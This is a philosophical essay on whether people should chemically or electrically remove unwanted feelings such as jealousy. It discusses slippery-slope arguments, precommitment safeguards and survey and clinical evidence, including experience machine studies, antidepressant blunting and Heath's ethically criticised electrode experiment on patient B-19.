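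A drug could weaken a person's responsiveness or their other aims without destroying them. If the pill for jealousy also made Ana care a little less about her patients, her colleagues might notice before she did. She could ask them to watch for this, and write down before taking the pill what she would be sorry to lose. The note would be most useful if someone later offered her another drug, because she would judge it by standards that the first drug had helped to form.

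## Whether removing one feeling leads to removing the next

In *Interpersonal Entanglement*, Yudkowsky recalls a friend who said he wanted to spend a million years having sex with "catgirls", Yudkowsky's word for artificial lovers without minds. Yudkowsky told him he would get bored. The friend said he would just modify his brain to prevent that, and Yudkowsky responded with a scream.

Boredom would normally end such a plan, and the friend wanted to remove it because it was in the way. He might have the same reason to remove anything else that could make him stop, such as loneliness, guilt or missing his sister. Each removal would leave him with one fewer reason to change his mind.

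The friend changed his mind within about two years, without living out his catgirl fantasy. Yudkowsky thinks the wish probably came from the pull of that fantasy and from how badly people grasp large numbers. But the friend could still get bored during those two years. If he could have edited his brain on the day of the conversation, he might never have reconsidered.

Yet in the same essay, Yudkowsky recommends small changes to what men and women want, so he must think people can make some changes without ending up like his friend with the catgirls.

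Someone who worries that removing one feeling leads to removing the next may have a logical slope in mind, where Ana's reason for removing her jealousy is an equally good reason for removing all her other feelings. Or they may mean a causal slope, where removing her jealousy makes her more likely to remove another feeling, whether or not she has a good reason. Either can exist without the other. A man who drinks a whisky because it's his birthday doesn't have the same reason to drink a sixth, but the first five may make him more likely to drink it. A woman who gives a beggar a pound because he needs it more than she does has the same reason to give away most of what she owns, but she probably won't.

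### What the first reason supports

*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2003) describes slippery slope arguments as having several layers. Rules influence decisions, and theories influence which rules people choose. Ana's decision to take one drug doesn't commit her to anything by itself, so we need to know which rule she was following.

Suppose her rule is to remove whatever causes friction. She would then have to remove not only her jealousy but also her sadness about her father, her distress when a patient dies, her worry when her partner is late, and even her liking for quiet evenings, since the neighbours sometimes have parties. Any wish can go unmet, and unmet wishes are frustrating, so the rule gives her a reason to remove every wish she has. She could stop only when she wanted nothing, or when her wishes matched whatever happened, as in Zinke's machine. She could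 instead remove only what causes a great deal of friction, but friction alone gives her no reason to set the threshold at one level rather than another.

Now suppose her rule is to remove the feelings she would reject on reflection. She thinks about her jealousy when she is calm and well informed, and finds that she hates it. Then she thinks about her distress when a patient dies, which may cause her more pain in a year than her jealousy does. She keeps the distress because she wouldn't want to be a nurse who didn't mind. This rule has a stopping point for anyone who, on reflection, wants to keep some painful feelings. It also rules out the electrode for anyone who wants their pleasure to be about something.

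Ana may not be sure where to stop removing feelings. She might, for example, be unable to decide whether she would reject her embarrassment about singing in public. But there is still a difference between the feelings she would clearly reject and those she would clearly keep, just as a lorryload of sand is a heap even though nobody can say how many grains make one.

A more serious problem with the rule is that each removal changes the person who judges the next one. Ana may endorse her distress about patients today and reject it once she is used to peaceful Thursdays. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) describes a similar problem with laws. He says that slopes can exist even when there is a principled distinction between the first step and the last, so we should ask whether the people who decide later will draw the line where we would. Being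 able to stop now is no comfort, because different people may be deciding later. Ana decides only for herself, but her later self could disagree with her much as other voters might.

### Gandhi's pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander tells a story that shows how this could happen. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into a murderer. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die. Then they offer him a million dollars to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anybody, and he could perhaps save lives by giving the money to charity. So he accepts, and they make him the same offer again.

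Gandhi might decide that he can safely take five pills but no more. But after five pills, he has only 95% of his original reluctance to kill, and he cares a little less about keeping it. If he is always comfortable losing another five points, he will next plan to stop at 90%, then at 85%, and so on until he is killing people.

Alexander's Gandhis are short-sighted, since each one plans his own stopping point and ignores what his successor will do. Suppose instead that every Gandhi could predict the choices of all the later ones. A Gandhi at 5% or below would take all the remaining pills, because he doesn't mind losing five points. At 6%, he would refuse, because one pill would take him to 5% and he would then go all the way to zero, a drop of six points. By the same reasoning, he would also refuse at 12%, 18% and every other multiple of six up to 96%. Starting from 100%, Gandhi would therefore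 take four pills and refuse the fifth.

Nobody could predict their own future feelings this accurately. Still, the calculation shows that Gandhi slides down the slope only if his values change and he either fails to foresee how they will change or fails to act on what he foresees.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala imagines a similar slide towards wireheading. You are having a bad day, so you modify your brain to feel a little better all the time. Permanent bliss then no longer seems so bad, and you modify your brain a little more. Sotala adds that you would envy people who were never unhappy, and that the option of changing your brain would always be there.

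Sotala also thinks competition might push people the same way, and cites a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and kept moving some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to do anything except reproduce, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala fears that people who shed whatever they no longer need will similarly outcompete everyone else.

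This supports a different worry from the one about bliss. People who were perfectly satisfied and did as little as possible wouldn't outcompete anyone. Competition is more likely to favour a nurse who never gets bored on night shifts and is back at work the day after a funeral. That could pressure Ana to remove one feeling after another, but she would end up working hard rather than wireheading.

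### How one removal could encourage another

Volokh defines a slippery slope as any case where a decision you like makes other people more likely to make one you oppose. He describes many ways this can happen in politics, and several could also affect one person over time.

The first step can make the second cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of the public want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition or stored tapes, and 60% want cameras with both. But 30% of those who want cameras think they cost too much. A proposal for the full system would therefore get 42% of the vote and fail, while a proposal for cameras alone would get 56% and pass. Once the cameras are up, nobody objects to the cost of installing them, so the full system would get 60% even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

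Ana might go through something like this without caring any less about her feelings. Suppose the burden of getting her first drug, in money, tests and worry, is 8, but the burden of getting a second would be only 2, because she already has a doctor and knows how she reacts. If losing her embarrassment about singing would be worth 5 to her, she would now get a drug for it, though she wouldn't have before.

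Removing one feeling can also leave another without a use. Some of Volokh's voters like cameras without face recognition least, since they would rather save the money or get full use out of the cameras. Similarly, Ana might be jealous and lonely on Thursdays, and the two feelings together might make her ask her partner to stay in. If she loses only the jealousy, she may feel lonely at home without wanting anything to change. She might then prefer to lose the loneliness too, although she would rather have kept both feelings than lost both.

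Precedents can also affect attitudes. Volokh thinks people often infer that a policy is right because it is law, which can be sensible when they have no time to investigate. They may also forget why they adopted it. A city might install cameras to photograph drivers who run red lights, and years later people might take this to mean that the government may film everything that happens in public. Similarly, Ana might take the drug because she had thought carefully and hated being jealous, but ten years later remember only that she was upset and took something for it. Her rule would then be to take something whenever she is upset, which has no stopping point, unlike the rule she started with.

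Ana could also misjudge how well the drug had worked. If her partner's friend moved to another city the month after Ana started taking it, she might credit the drug with her peaceful Thursdays. The benefits of a drug like this are easier to notice than its drawbacks. Ana would notice at once that she had slept well, but she might not notice that she had stopped asking her partner how he was.

Small losses are especially easy to miss. If each of ten drugs reduced a woman's tenderness by 5%, she would have about 60% of it left after the tenth. She would probably have refused a single drug that took away 40%, but she might never notice each 5% loss.

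Volokh also cites an experiment in which half of the participants thought a mid-range camera was a better deal than a cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive camera, people preferred the mid-range one to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, losing both jealousy and grief may seem extreme to Ana while she has both, but after she has lost one, losing the other too may look like a moderate choice between staying as she is and permanent bliss.

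None of this shows that Ana would go on to remove the next feeling. Volokh lists six ways in which registering guns might lead to confiscating them, and finds only two fairly plausible. He also says that a first step can sometimes make the second less likely, and that we have to take some first steps anyway. If Ana refuses a drug only because she is afraid of the next one, she misses out on the great deal of good it would do her.

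### A model of attachment

Suppose that removing any one of her feelings would benefit Ana by 10, and that her attachment to each feeling starts at 9. She removes a feeling if the benefit is greater than her attachment to it, so she removes her jealousy. If this makes her 10% less attached to her other feelings, her attachment to each falls to 8.1, then to about 7.3 after the next removal. Her attachment keeps falling, so she never stops. But if she regrets losing her jealousy and becomes 20% more attached to the rest, her attachment rises to 10.8, which is more than the benefit, so she stops after one removal.

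These numbers are only illustrative. They also make the slide too easy, because if her attachment stayed at 9 she would remove everything anyway. To see what a change in attachment can do, suppose that she starts with different attachments:

| Feeling | Attachment at first | Attachment when its turn comes, if each removal cuts the rest by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Jealousy | 9 | 9 |
| Sadness about her father | 11 | 9.9 |
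| Boredom | 12 | 9.72 |
| Distress when a patient dies | 13.5 | 9.84 |

If her attachments didn't change, she would remove only her jealousy. If each removal weakened her other attachments by 10%, she would remove all four feelings, including three she would have refused to remove at first.

This slide depends on each feeling being only slightly harder to give up than the one before. If Ana's sadness about her father had started at 12 instead of 11, both it and her boredom would still be at 10.8 after she lost her jealousy, and she would stop there. Few people's feelings are likely to form such a neat series, and some attachments, such as Ana's concern for her partner's safety, may be far stronger than the rest.

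The benefit might also fall, since people would probably remove their most painful feelings first. Suppose all Ana's attachments start at 9 again, and that after she removes one feeling, the remaining attachments fall to 8.1 while the benefit of removing another falls from 10 to 8. She would stop, even though she cared less about her feelings than before.

Whether removing one feeling weakens or strengthens people's attachment to the rest is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the person and the drug. The blogger who got rid of her monogamy overcame her resentment partly by remembering earlier changes to herself that she didn't regret, so one change seems to have made another easier. But she is only one person, and people who have had electrodes in their brains would be a better guide to more direct methods. Everyday experience supports both possibilities. *And the Next Thing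 You Know* (Anderson et al., 2025), a study of how people judge slippery slope arguments, begins with the familiar warning that if you eat one cookie today, you will want ten tomorrow. Some people do want more, but others feel slightly sick and eat an apple instead.

### Editing in the other direction

Some people expect that anyone who could edit their desires would move away from wireheading. Bookshops sell many books on resisting cake or saving for retirement and hardly any on enjoying being poor, which suggests that people would mostly use the technology to strengthen their long-term aims against temptation. Ana might give herself more patience, or more interest in the people she treats, and the electrode would then appeal to her even less.

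The books people buy are better evidence of what they wish they wanted than of what they would do if changing their feelings were easy. People buy books about dieting because dieting is hard. If one pill removed the desire for cake and another removed regret about eating it, it isn't obvious which would sell better. Bookshops also have whole shelves on accepting yourself and letting go of ambition.

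*Saving Machines From Themselves*, by the philosopher Peter Suber (2002), suggests that people would use self-modification both to remove troublesome desires and to remove their guilt about them. Suber writes mainly about future machines that could rewrite their own code, but thinks humans would face the same questions if they had precise enough drugs or surgery. An alcoholic may want to drink and also want to stop wanting to. If the second desire is stronger, she will use the new technology to remove her desire to drink. But if she wants to drink more than she wants to quit, she may use it to remove her guilt. Self-modification helps whichever desire is stronger when she uses it, whether or not she would endorse that desire on reflection.

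So the same pill could make one person more determined and help another give up. The timing of the choice would also matter. Someone who edits their desires on a relaxed Sunday morning will probably choose differently from someone who does it at two in the morning after an argument.

### Sliding and learning

Even if removing one feeling does lead to removing another, the later removals may be good decisions. Douglas (2010), in *Intertemporal Disagreement and Empirical Slippery Slope Arguments*, points out a tension in arguments that predict that a mild step will lead to an extreme one and then condemn the extreme one. If people who have tried the mild step go on to choose the extreme one, their choice may be some evidence in its favour, because they know more about such things than we do. Douglas mentions an American preacher who opposed freeing slaves because it might one day lead to black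 governors and judges. If freeing the slaves did help bring that about, the later steps were right, and the preacher was wrong to count them as a reason against the first.

If Ana decides, after a year on a drug that removes jealousy, that she would also like to lose her embarrassment, she may have learned that people can lose a painful feeling and still be themselves. But Douglas's argument works only if her experience has made her a better judge. It is much weaker if the drug has made her care less about everything, because she would then want more drugs even if she had learned nothing.

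Suber describes a being that changes itself to pursue one desire, finds that it now has another, and changes itself again. He calls this "desire surfing" and sees no reason it should ever end. He doesn't think it is always bad. Someone might set out to find the secret of joy and end up deciding, like some Greek sages, that tranquillity is better. Many sensible adults have become people their younger selves would have deplored. If each step harms nobody else and the person competently agrees to it, Suber thinks others have no right to interfere.

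His argument shows why nobody should force Ana to stop, but she can still ask whether she wants to start. Agreeing to each step isn't the same as agreeing to the final result, and the original Gandhi agreed only to the first few pills. It would help Ana to know whether a later wish came from something she had learned or directly from the drug. If she had learned something, she should be able to explain it to someone who had never taken the drug, and that person might be persuaded. If she could say only that she no longer minded, that would be evidence that the drug worked, but it would tell the other person nothing more.

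### Deciding where to stop

Alexander suggests that Gandhi should fix a limit before he takes the first pill, such as swearing to take only five. The limit would serve as a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which is a choice that people settle on because it stands out, even if it is otherwise arbitrary. If he didn't trust himself, he could give his most valued possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth pill.

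Volokh argues that a constitutional right that firmly prevents an extreme law can make a moderate one easier to accept, because voters no longer fear what comes next. Similarly, Ana might feel freer to take a drug for jealousy if she were sure she would never take one that stopped her caring whether her partner got home safely. This limit is better than a cap on the number of drugs because she can remember the reason for it. A cap of three would be easier to check, but she may later wonder why she chose three.

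A promise works only while Ana still cares about keeping it. If the drug makes her less anxious about changing herself, she may come to see her old limit as a mistake she made out of anxiety. A penalty avoids this problem, since Gandhi would lose his possessions whether or not he still agreed with the reason for the penalty. But a later Ana could decide that the next drug was worth the penalty, or ask her friend not to enforce it. The friend would then have to decide whether to honor her original request or her new one.

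Waiting periods work well when the problem is impatience. Alexander describes playing a computer game when he has work the next day. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seem very attractive and losing ten minutes of sleep hardly seems to matter. He feels the same at 12:10, and he is still playing at sunrise. If Ana asked for a drug at nine o'clock one Thursday, when she was most miserable, she might well feel differently after a few days. A wait of exactly one week would be less useful, because it would end on another Thursday, when she might be just as miserable.

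But waiting doesn't help much if an earlier drug has already changed what she wants. She could spend a year thinking about the second drug and still judge it by the feelings the first drug left her with. The catgirl enthusiast's two years helped him because nobody had altered his brain in the meantime.

A drug that Ana could stop taking seems safer still, but only if she would want to stop if it turned out to be a mistake. A drug that made her indifferent to what she had lost would take away that motive. The more indifferent it made her, the less likely she would be to stop. A permanent treatment with an antidote has the same weakness.

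Suber mentions changes that expire after a set time, which would reverse the default. Suppose Ana's drug lasts for six months and she can't have another dose until a month after it has worn off. She would then decide with her jealousy back and a fresh memory of living without it. This is probably the best safeguard, since she would be comparing the two lives while caring about everything she cared about at the start. But the drug might have lasting effects she couldn't detect, or her jealousy might come back worse and push her into taking another dose. And if she had left her partner during those six months, the return of her old feelings wouldn't bring him back.

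Ana could also ask other people to tell her if she seemed colder. Someone who saw her twice a year would be more useful than someone who saw her every day, who could get used to small changes as easily as she did. She should choose people who don't take the drug and gain nothing from the answer, which rules out her partner and anyone who sells it. But if Ana no longer minds being cold, she can agree with them and carry on, or stop seeing them.

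She could prevent this by agreeing in advance that her friend may overrule her and have the change reversed if it goes wrong. Suber compares this arrangement to a living will. The person has to define "wrong" clearly enough that the decision is their own. Ana might write that if her partner were three hours late one night and she wasn't worried, her doctor should stop the drug, even if she objected. Without such instructions, Suber thinks, restoring a contented and competent person against her will would be like "deprogramming" a Methodist who had become a Muslim. He would find it easier to justify if the drug had left her unable to make decisions, just as people sober up a friend before he gets married.

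Written instructions give a person's earlier standards power over their later self, whether or not those standards were better. If Tom had foreseen his treatment, he might have told his sister to bring back his compulsion if he ever seemed happy without it. She would then have had to decide for herself whether his later happiness was a good reason to ignore his instructions, because the instructions couldn't settle that.

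## What people choose, and what happened when feelings were altered

Ana and Tom are invented, so their choices can't show what real people would do. Researchers have asked thousands of people which traits and feelings they would change, and doctors have changed patients' feelings with drugs and electrodes. The surveys are evidence of what people value, although most people could value the wrong things. The patients' cases are better evidence of what a change does to someone, and a few of the patients could ask for more.

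### Pills for memory and pills for kindness

In four studies reported in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Riis, Simmons and Goodwin asked young, healthy people about drugs that would improve their abilities or character. They also had people rate how fundamental each of 19 traits was to who someone is. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), reflexes were rated lowest, just below rote memory and the ability to stay awake, while mood, self-confidence, empathy and kindness were rated highest.

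People were much less willing to take a pill to improve a trait they considered fundamental. For example, they would rather improve their concentration than their social ease. Their most common worry was about staying authentic. The more morally acceptable they found a drug, the more they wanted it to be legal, but moral acceptability didn't predict whether they would take it themselves.

The list did not include jealousy. Emotional recovery ranked in the middle, above creativity and below mood. If people think of jealousy as part of how someone loves, they would probably rank it higher and be more reluctant to alter it.

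This reluctance may only mean that people don't want to become kinder, so it doesn't show that they are guarding the kindness they have. The Psychologist reports a later survey of 800 people by Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin, who also worked on the pill studies. The survey suggests that people are less keen to improve their honesty, compassion and fairness than traits unrelated to morality. We would learn more by asking how much someone would have to be paid to become *less* kind.

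The reluctance also depended on wording. Riis and his colleagues wrote advertising lines that presented some drugs as enabling people to be themselves and others as enhancing them. With the "enabling" line, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait, and they no longer preferred pills for the less fundamental ones. The wording may have mattered because people wanted to know whether the drug would express who they were or replace it, and not because their reluctance was shallow, as a sceptic would say. The unwilling Ana, who hates being jealous, could honestly describe her drug as enabling, but the willing Ana couldn't.

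Wording had a smaller effect in a much larger survey, which covered looks, health and productivity but not emotions. In *Human Enhancement Technologies*, Immordino, Macis and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,556 American adults a description of one implant or genetic treatment, with details varied at random. About 53% said they would have it. Presenting the same change as an enhancement rather than as restoring something lost lowered that figure by about five percentage points, as much as severe side effects did. In the health and productivity versions, about 28% said they would refuse no matter how large the benefit. They mentioned human nature and moral limits far more often than those who accepted, but most didn't want to forbid the technology to others.

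A sizeable minority say they wouldn't give up some parts of how they are, whatever they were offered in return, which is a more absolute position than Cohen's conservatism. Ana's drug would be hard to classify in a survey like this, because it could count either as restoring her to how she was before her father left, when she didn't mind Thursdays, or as improving on how she has been since.

### Wanting to be angry

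Some people want more unpleasant feelings than they have. In *The secret to happiness*, Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,324 students in eight countries, including Brazil, Ghana, Germany and Singapore. According to *Is Happiness Feeling What's "Right"?* (He and Sahi, 2020), the students rated how often they wanted to feel each of 18 emotions, and then how often they did feel them, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("all the time"). The emotions included love, trust, calmness, anger and hatred. The students also answered standard questions about life satisfaction and symptoms of depression.

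On average, the students wanted to feel more love and less anger than they did. But 11% wanted to feel emotions like love and empathy less often, and 10% wanted to feel ones like anger and hatred more often, according to Mad in America's *More to Happiness Than Feeling Good, Study Finds*. Students whose feelings were closer to the ones they wanted tended to be more satisfied and less depressed, even if they wanted to feel worse than they did.

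To apply the measure to jealousy, suppose both Anas feel jealous at a level of 4. The unwilling Ana wants to be at 1, a gap of 3, and the willing Ana wants to be at 3, a gap of 1. A drug that brought them both down to 1 would close the unwilling Ana's gap but widen the willing Ana's to 2. If the pattern held for jealousy, and if closing the gap was what made people happier, the drug would help the unwilling Ana and harm the willing one.

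Both of these are large assumptions. Tamir and colleagues measured everything at one time and changed nobody's feelings, so unhappiness may cause the gap rather than result from it. Depression, for example, brings many unwanted feelings. The list also left out sadness, fear and guilt, which are important to anyone deciding whether to keep painful feelings. In China and Ghana, the pattern didn't hold for love and trust. He and Sahi report that the researchers suggest people whose basic needs are unmet may benefit from these feelings whether or not they want them. The World Database of Happiness, which collects findings from such research, excludes the study on the grounds that none of its questionnaires validly measured happiness.

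The results also don't show whether Ana should lose her jealousy or come to approve of it, since either change would close her gap and give her the same score.

Other people's feelings seem to matter as well. In *Feeling right is feeling good*, De Leersnyder, Kim and Mesquita (2015) compared the emotions of 30 European Americans, 80 Koreans and 266 Belgians in certain situations with the average pattern in each person's own culture. In each group, people whose emotions were closer to the local pattern in the situations that mattered most to their culture tended to have higher well-being. This gives some support to the worry about the last few jealous people in Ana's town, and may also suggest that the first person to take the drug runs a risk. But the groups were small, especially the American one, and again the researchers didn't change anyone's emotions.

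Not everybody wants to be as happy as possible. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* argues from international data that wanting maximum happiness is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Many other people think a more moderate level is ideal. Pearce's proposal to raise everyone's hedonic set point may therefore appeal much less in some countries than in others, even if it were safe.

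### Inside and outside the machine

Nozick expected most people to refuse his experience machine, and when they read the original story, they do. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave it to 79 first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of them, or 84%, preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused didn't accept the terms of the story. Some worried, for example, that the machine would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had told readers to leave these aside. In a 2018 study, Guido Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality departed from the story's terms in such ways, as did 39% of the laypeople.

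In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by telling students that they had been living in a machine all along and asking whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Only 13% chose to leave when told that they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people mainly want to keep the life they have, whether or not it is real. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), and adds that dislike of risk may also play a part.

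These groups were tiny. The prison version had 24 students, so 13% means three people. The philosopher Basil Smith also pointed out that anyone who left the machine would lose every relationship they could remember. A student who stayed may have done so out of loyalty to her friends, even if they were simulated, rather than a preference for the status quo.

De Brigard treats the preference for one's present life as a bias, while Cohen would call some of it reasonable. The surveys can't settle this disagreement because both views predict the same answers, but they suggest that attachment to what one has is common and strong.

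To reduce the effect of people's preference for the life they already have, Weijers invented a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other for good. About 55% of students thought he would do best to choose the machine, up from 16%. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 percentage points of the rise to rewriting the story to remove distractions, 12 to asking about a stranger instead of the reader, and another 12 to giving the stranger a divided past.

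But Boris has far more fun in the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that people could choose the machine for him and still value reality, as long as they valued the extra pleasure more. He rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Of these, 73 (90%) chose reality. Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist ought to say. This omission is less serious than it looks, because he asked people to explain their choices and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

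Most people seem to want contact with reality, but about half would give it up for a much more enjoyable life, at least when choosing for a stranger. This result is far from both the refusal Nozick expected and the view that only pleasure counts.

Weijers later tested how much of reality's appeal comes from the people in it. He offered 140 American adults a machine in which they would meet only simulated people, and 42% thought they should accept. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines and would be out of reach either way, and 68% of this group thought they should accept. This fits Tomasik's explanation that people refuse the tank partly because they care about others. But Weijers had asked participants to ignore how others would be affected, so they seem to have wanted the company of the people they loved, and not just those people's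 welfare.

In the survey closest to Ana's choice, from 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill, and the share who accepted rose from 29% to 53%. The pill would change how people felt without changing what they perceived, so they would keep their real friends and jobs but might feel delighted at a funeral. The survey therefore tests whether people want their feelings to suit the situation, not whether they want to live in the real world. Some of those who refused may have cared about fitting feelings, and others may just have disliked the idea of being on drugs.

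### Numb, but less depressed

Millions of people already take antidepressants for painful feelings. These drugs can relieve depression, but many people who take them say their other feelings have faded too, which doctors call emotional blunting.

In 2014, John Read and colleagues published a survey of 1,829 New Zealanders who had taken antidepressants. About 83% said the drugs had reduced their depression, but 60% said they had felt emotionally numb, 52% had not felt like themselves, and 39% had cared less about other people. In a 2017 survey of 669 patients by Guy Goodwin and colleagues, 46% reported emotional blunting. People who volunteer for a survey about side effects may have had more of them than most. Depression can also make people numb, and in Goodwin's survey those with the most blunting tended to be the most depressed, so some of the numbness probably came from the illness.

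An experiment reported in 2023 avoided that difficulty by testing healthy people. Christelle Langley and colleagues gave 66 volunteers either escitalopram, a common SSRI, or a placebo for at least three weeks. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers who tested them knew who was taking which. In one test, the volunteers repeatedly chose between two images. One earned a reward four times out of five and the other once in five, and at some point the odds switched without warning. Volunteers on escitalopram were less sensitive to the rewards and penalties when deciding what to do next. On most tests of memory and attention, the two groups did about equally well.

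Langley's group thought this might help to explain blunting, since people who respond less to rewards may also get less from them. That is plausible, but feedback in a computer task is very different from love or grief. Three weeks is also a short time, and Berridge's rat experiments showed that responding to a reward and enjoying it can occur separately.

Still, the evidence as a whole supports one of the worries about Ana's pill. A drug that weakens one painful feeling can also weaken several pleasant ones, and sometimes a person's concern for others. It is less clear whether people fail to notice these changes. Many patients noticed their numbness and disliked it, so they evidently kept enough of their old standards to object, and some stop taking the drug because of it. But a survey would miss anyone who had become numb without realising it, because they would have ticked "no".

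### The patient called B-19

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, was putting electrodes into people's brains before Olds and Milner published their work on rats. *Wireheading* (Taylor, 2012), a student essay that draws on a popular book quoting Heath, reports that he treated 26 severely ill psychiatric patients between 1950 and 1952. When he stimulated the septal area, they reported pleasure. One severely depressed woman told him he must be hitting "some goody place". The current also relieved the pain of people with cancer and arthritis.

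In 1972, Heath and his colleague Charles Moan published "Septal Stimulation for the Initiation of Heterosexual Behavior in a Homosexual Male". Their patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and severe depression who had considered suicide. He was attracted to men and had never had sex with a woman. Moan and Heath wanted to find out whether pleasure from an electrode could lead him to have sex with women.

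Moan and Heath began by showing him a film of a man and a woman having sex, which he disliked. Over the following days they stimulated his septal area, then gave him a button to stimulate it himself. He pressed it more than a thousand times in a three-hour session and protested when they disconnected him. He became more interested in sex and began to notice the women on the staff. When they showed him the film again, he became aroused and masturbated. He then said he would like to try sex with a woman, so they hired a prostitute. After they stimulated him again, she spent about two hours with him in the laboratory, and the two had intercourse while the equipment recorded his brain activity.

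Nearly a year later, B-19 told the researchers that he had been having an affair with a married woman for ten months. He said he had also had sex with men twice, because he needed money. Moan and Heath considered the treatment a success.

The result is very weak evidence that they had changed whom he was attracted to. They had one patient and nobody to compare him with. The current made him sexually aroused in general, so he might have responded to almost any sexual film or partner. They didn't test whether he had become less attracted to men, and many gay men have had affairs with women without such treatment. The report of his later life came from B-19 himself, who knew what his doctors hoped to hear. Berridge's doubts about the early electrodes also apply here, so the electrode may not have given him much pleasure.

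The ethical objections would remain even if the treatment had worked. B-19 was young, suicidal and dependent on the people who proposed the experiment, so he was in a poor position to refuse. He said he wanted to try sex with a woman, but only after days of stimulation meant to produce that wish. If his doctors relied on it to justify the next step, they were using a desire they had created. They also treated the woman they hired merely as a means of carrying out the experiment.

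Moan and Heath also treated his attraction to men as the thing that needed to change. Most American psychiatrists at the time would have agreed, but at the end of 1973 the American Psychiatric Association voted to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder. Much of the trouble that homosexuality caused men like B-19 came from other people's disapproval and from laws against gay sex. Removing his attraction would have reduced that trouble by changing him instead of the people who caused it. Earp and colleagues would still let a competent adult choose such a treatment after careful thought, but B-19 probably had no chance to think carefully while he was pressing that button.

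His case combines two of the changes someone might make to Ana. The electrode stimulation was wireheading in the narrow sense, but the researchers used it to try to replace a desire. If they had succeeded, he would have ended up wanting real women and caring how they responded. Wireheading was therefore the means of removing a troublesome preference, which is the reverse of the worry that a first removal leads to permanent bliss.

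### Turning up the current

Patients who can control their own stimulation are a better test of whether one change leads to another. Heath said that people don't press the button constantly "as long as they're feeling good", and Taylor infers that most healthy people would be satisfied with a moderate amount. But Heath's patients weren't healthy, so his remark is poor evidence about healthy people.

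In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. She found that it could also produce erotic sensations. Eventually she stimulated herself all day, neglecting to wash and ignoring her family, and she developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Several times she begged her relatives to keep the device away from her, and each time she soon demanded it back.

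She is the nearest human equivalent of Olds's rats. Her relatives had to decide whether to honour her earlier request or her later one, as Ana's friend would. She still had her second-order preference, since she went on asking for help, but it was too weak to stop her. She had a history of addiction, so other people might have coped better. What happened to her also depended on a reward she could repeat every few seconds. A drug that removed Ana's jealousy would give Ana no such reward, and a second dose would do no more than the first.

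"How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 paper by Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, describes a patient who behaved very differently. He was a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety, and he had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. As his doctor raised the voltage, he became happier and less anxious. At the highest setting, though, he found the happiness overwhelming, and his anxiety returned. They settled on a middle setting at which he felt roughly normal. The next day, before going home, he asked the doctor to turn it up a little so that he would be a bit happier over the next few weeks. The doctor refused, and the man accepted this.

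He asked for a better mood, not the removal of any particular feeling, and he didn't ask for the most he could get. That counts against the idea that anyone who has felt artificial happiness will want it without limit. But he had only just felt the higher settings, and a doctor controlled them. If he had controlled them himself at home and raised them slightly every few weeks, he might have ended up more like the woman.

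It is hard to say whether the doctor was right. He could point to the danger of mania and to his duty to treat illness. The patient could reply that many people are naturally a bit happier than he was, and nobody thinks their mood should be lowered. Calling his current mood normal isn't enough to answer him, because his doctor had set it with a dial the day before.

As a safeguard, Taylor suggests that anyone who wants a higher maximum should first spend some time with no stimulation. This safeguard resembles Suber's idea of changes that expire. For this man, however, it would have meant going back to his obsessions and anxiety, and someone in that state might agree to almost any voltage.
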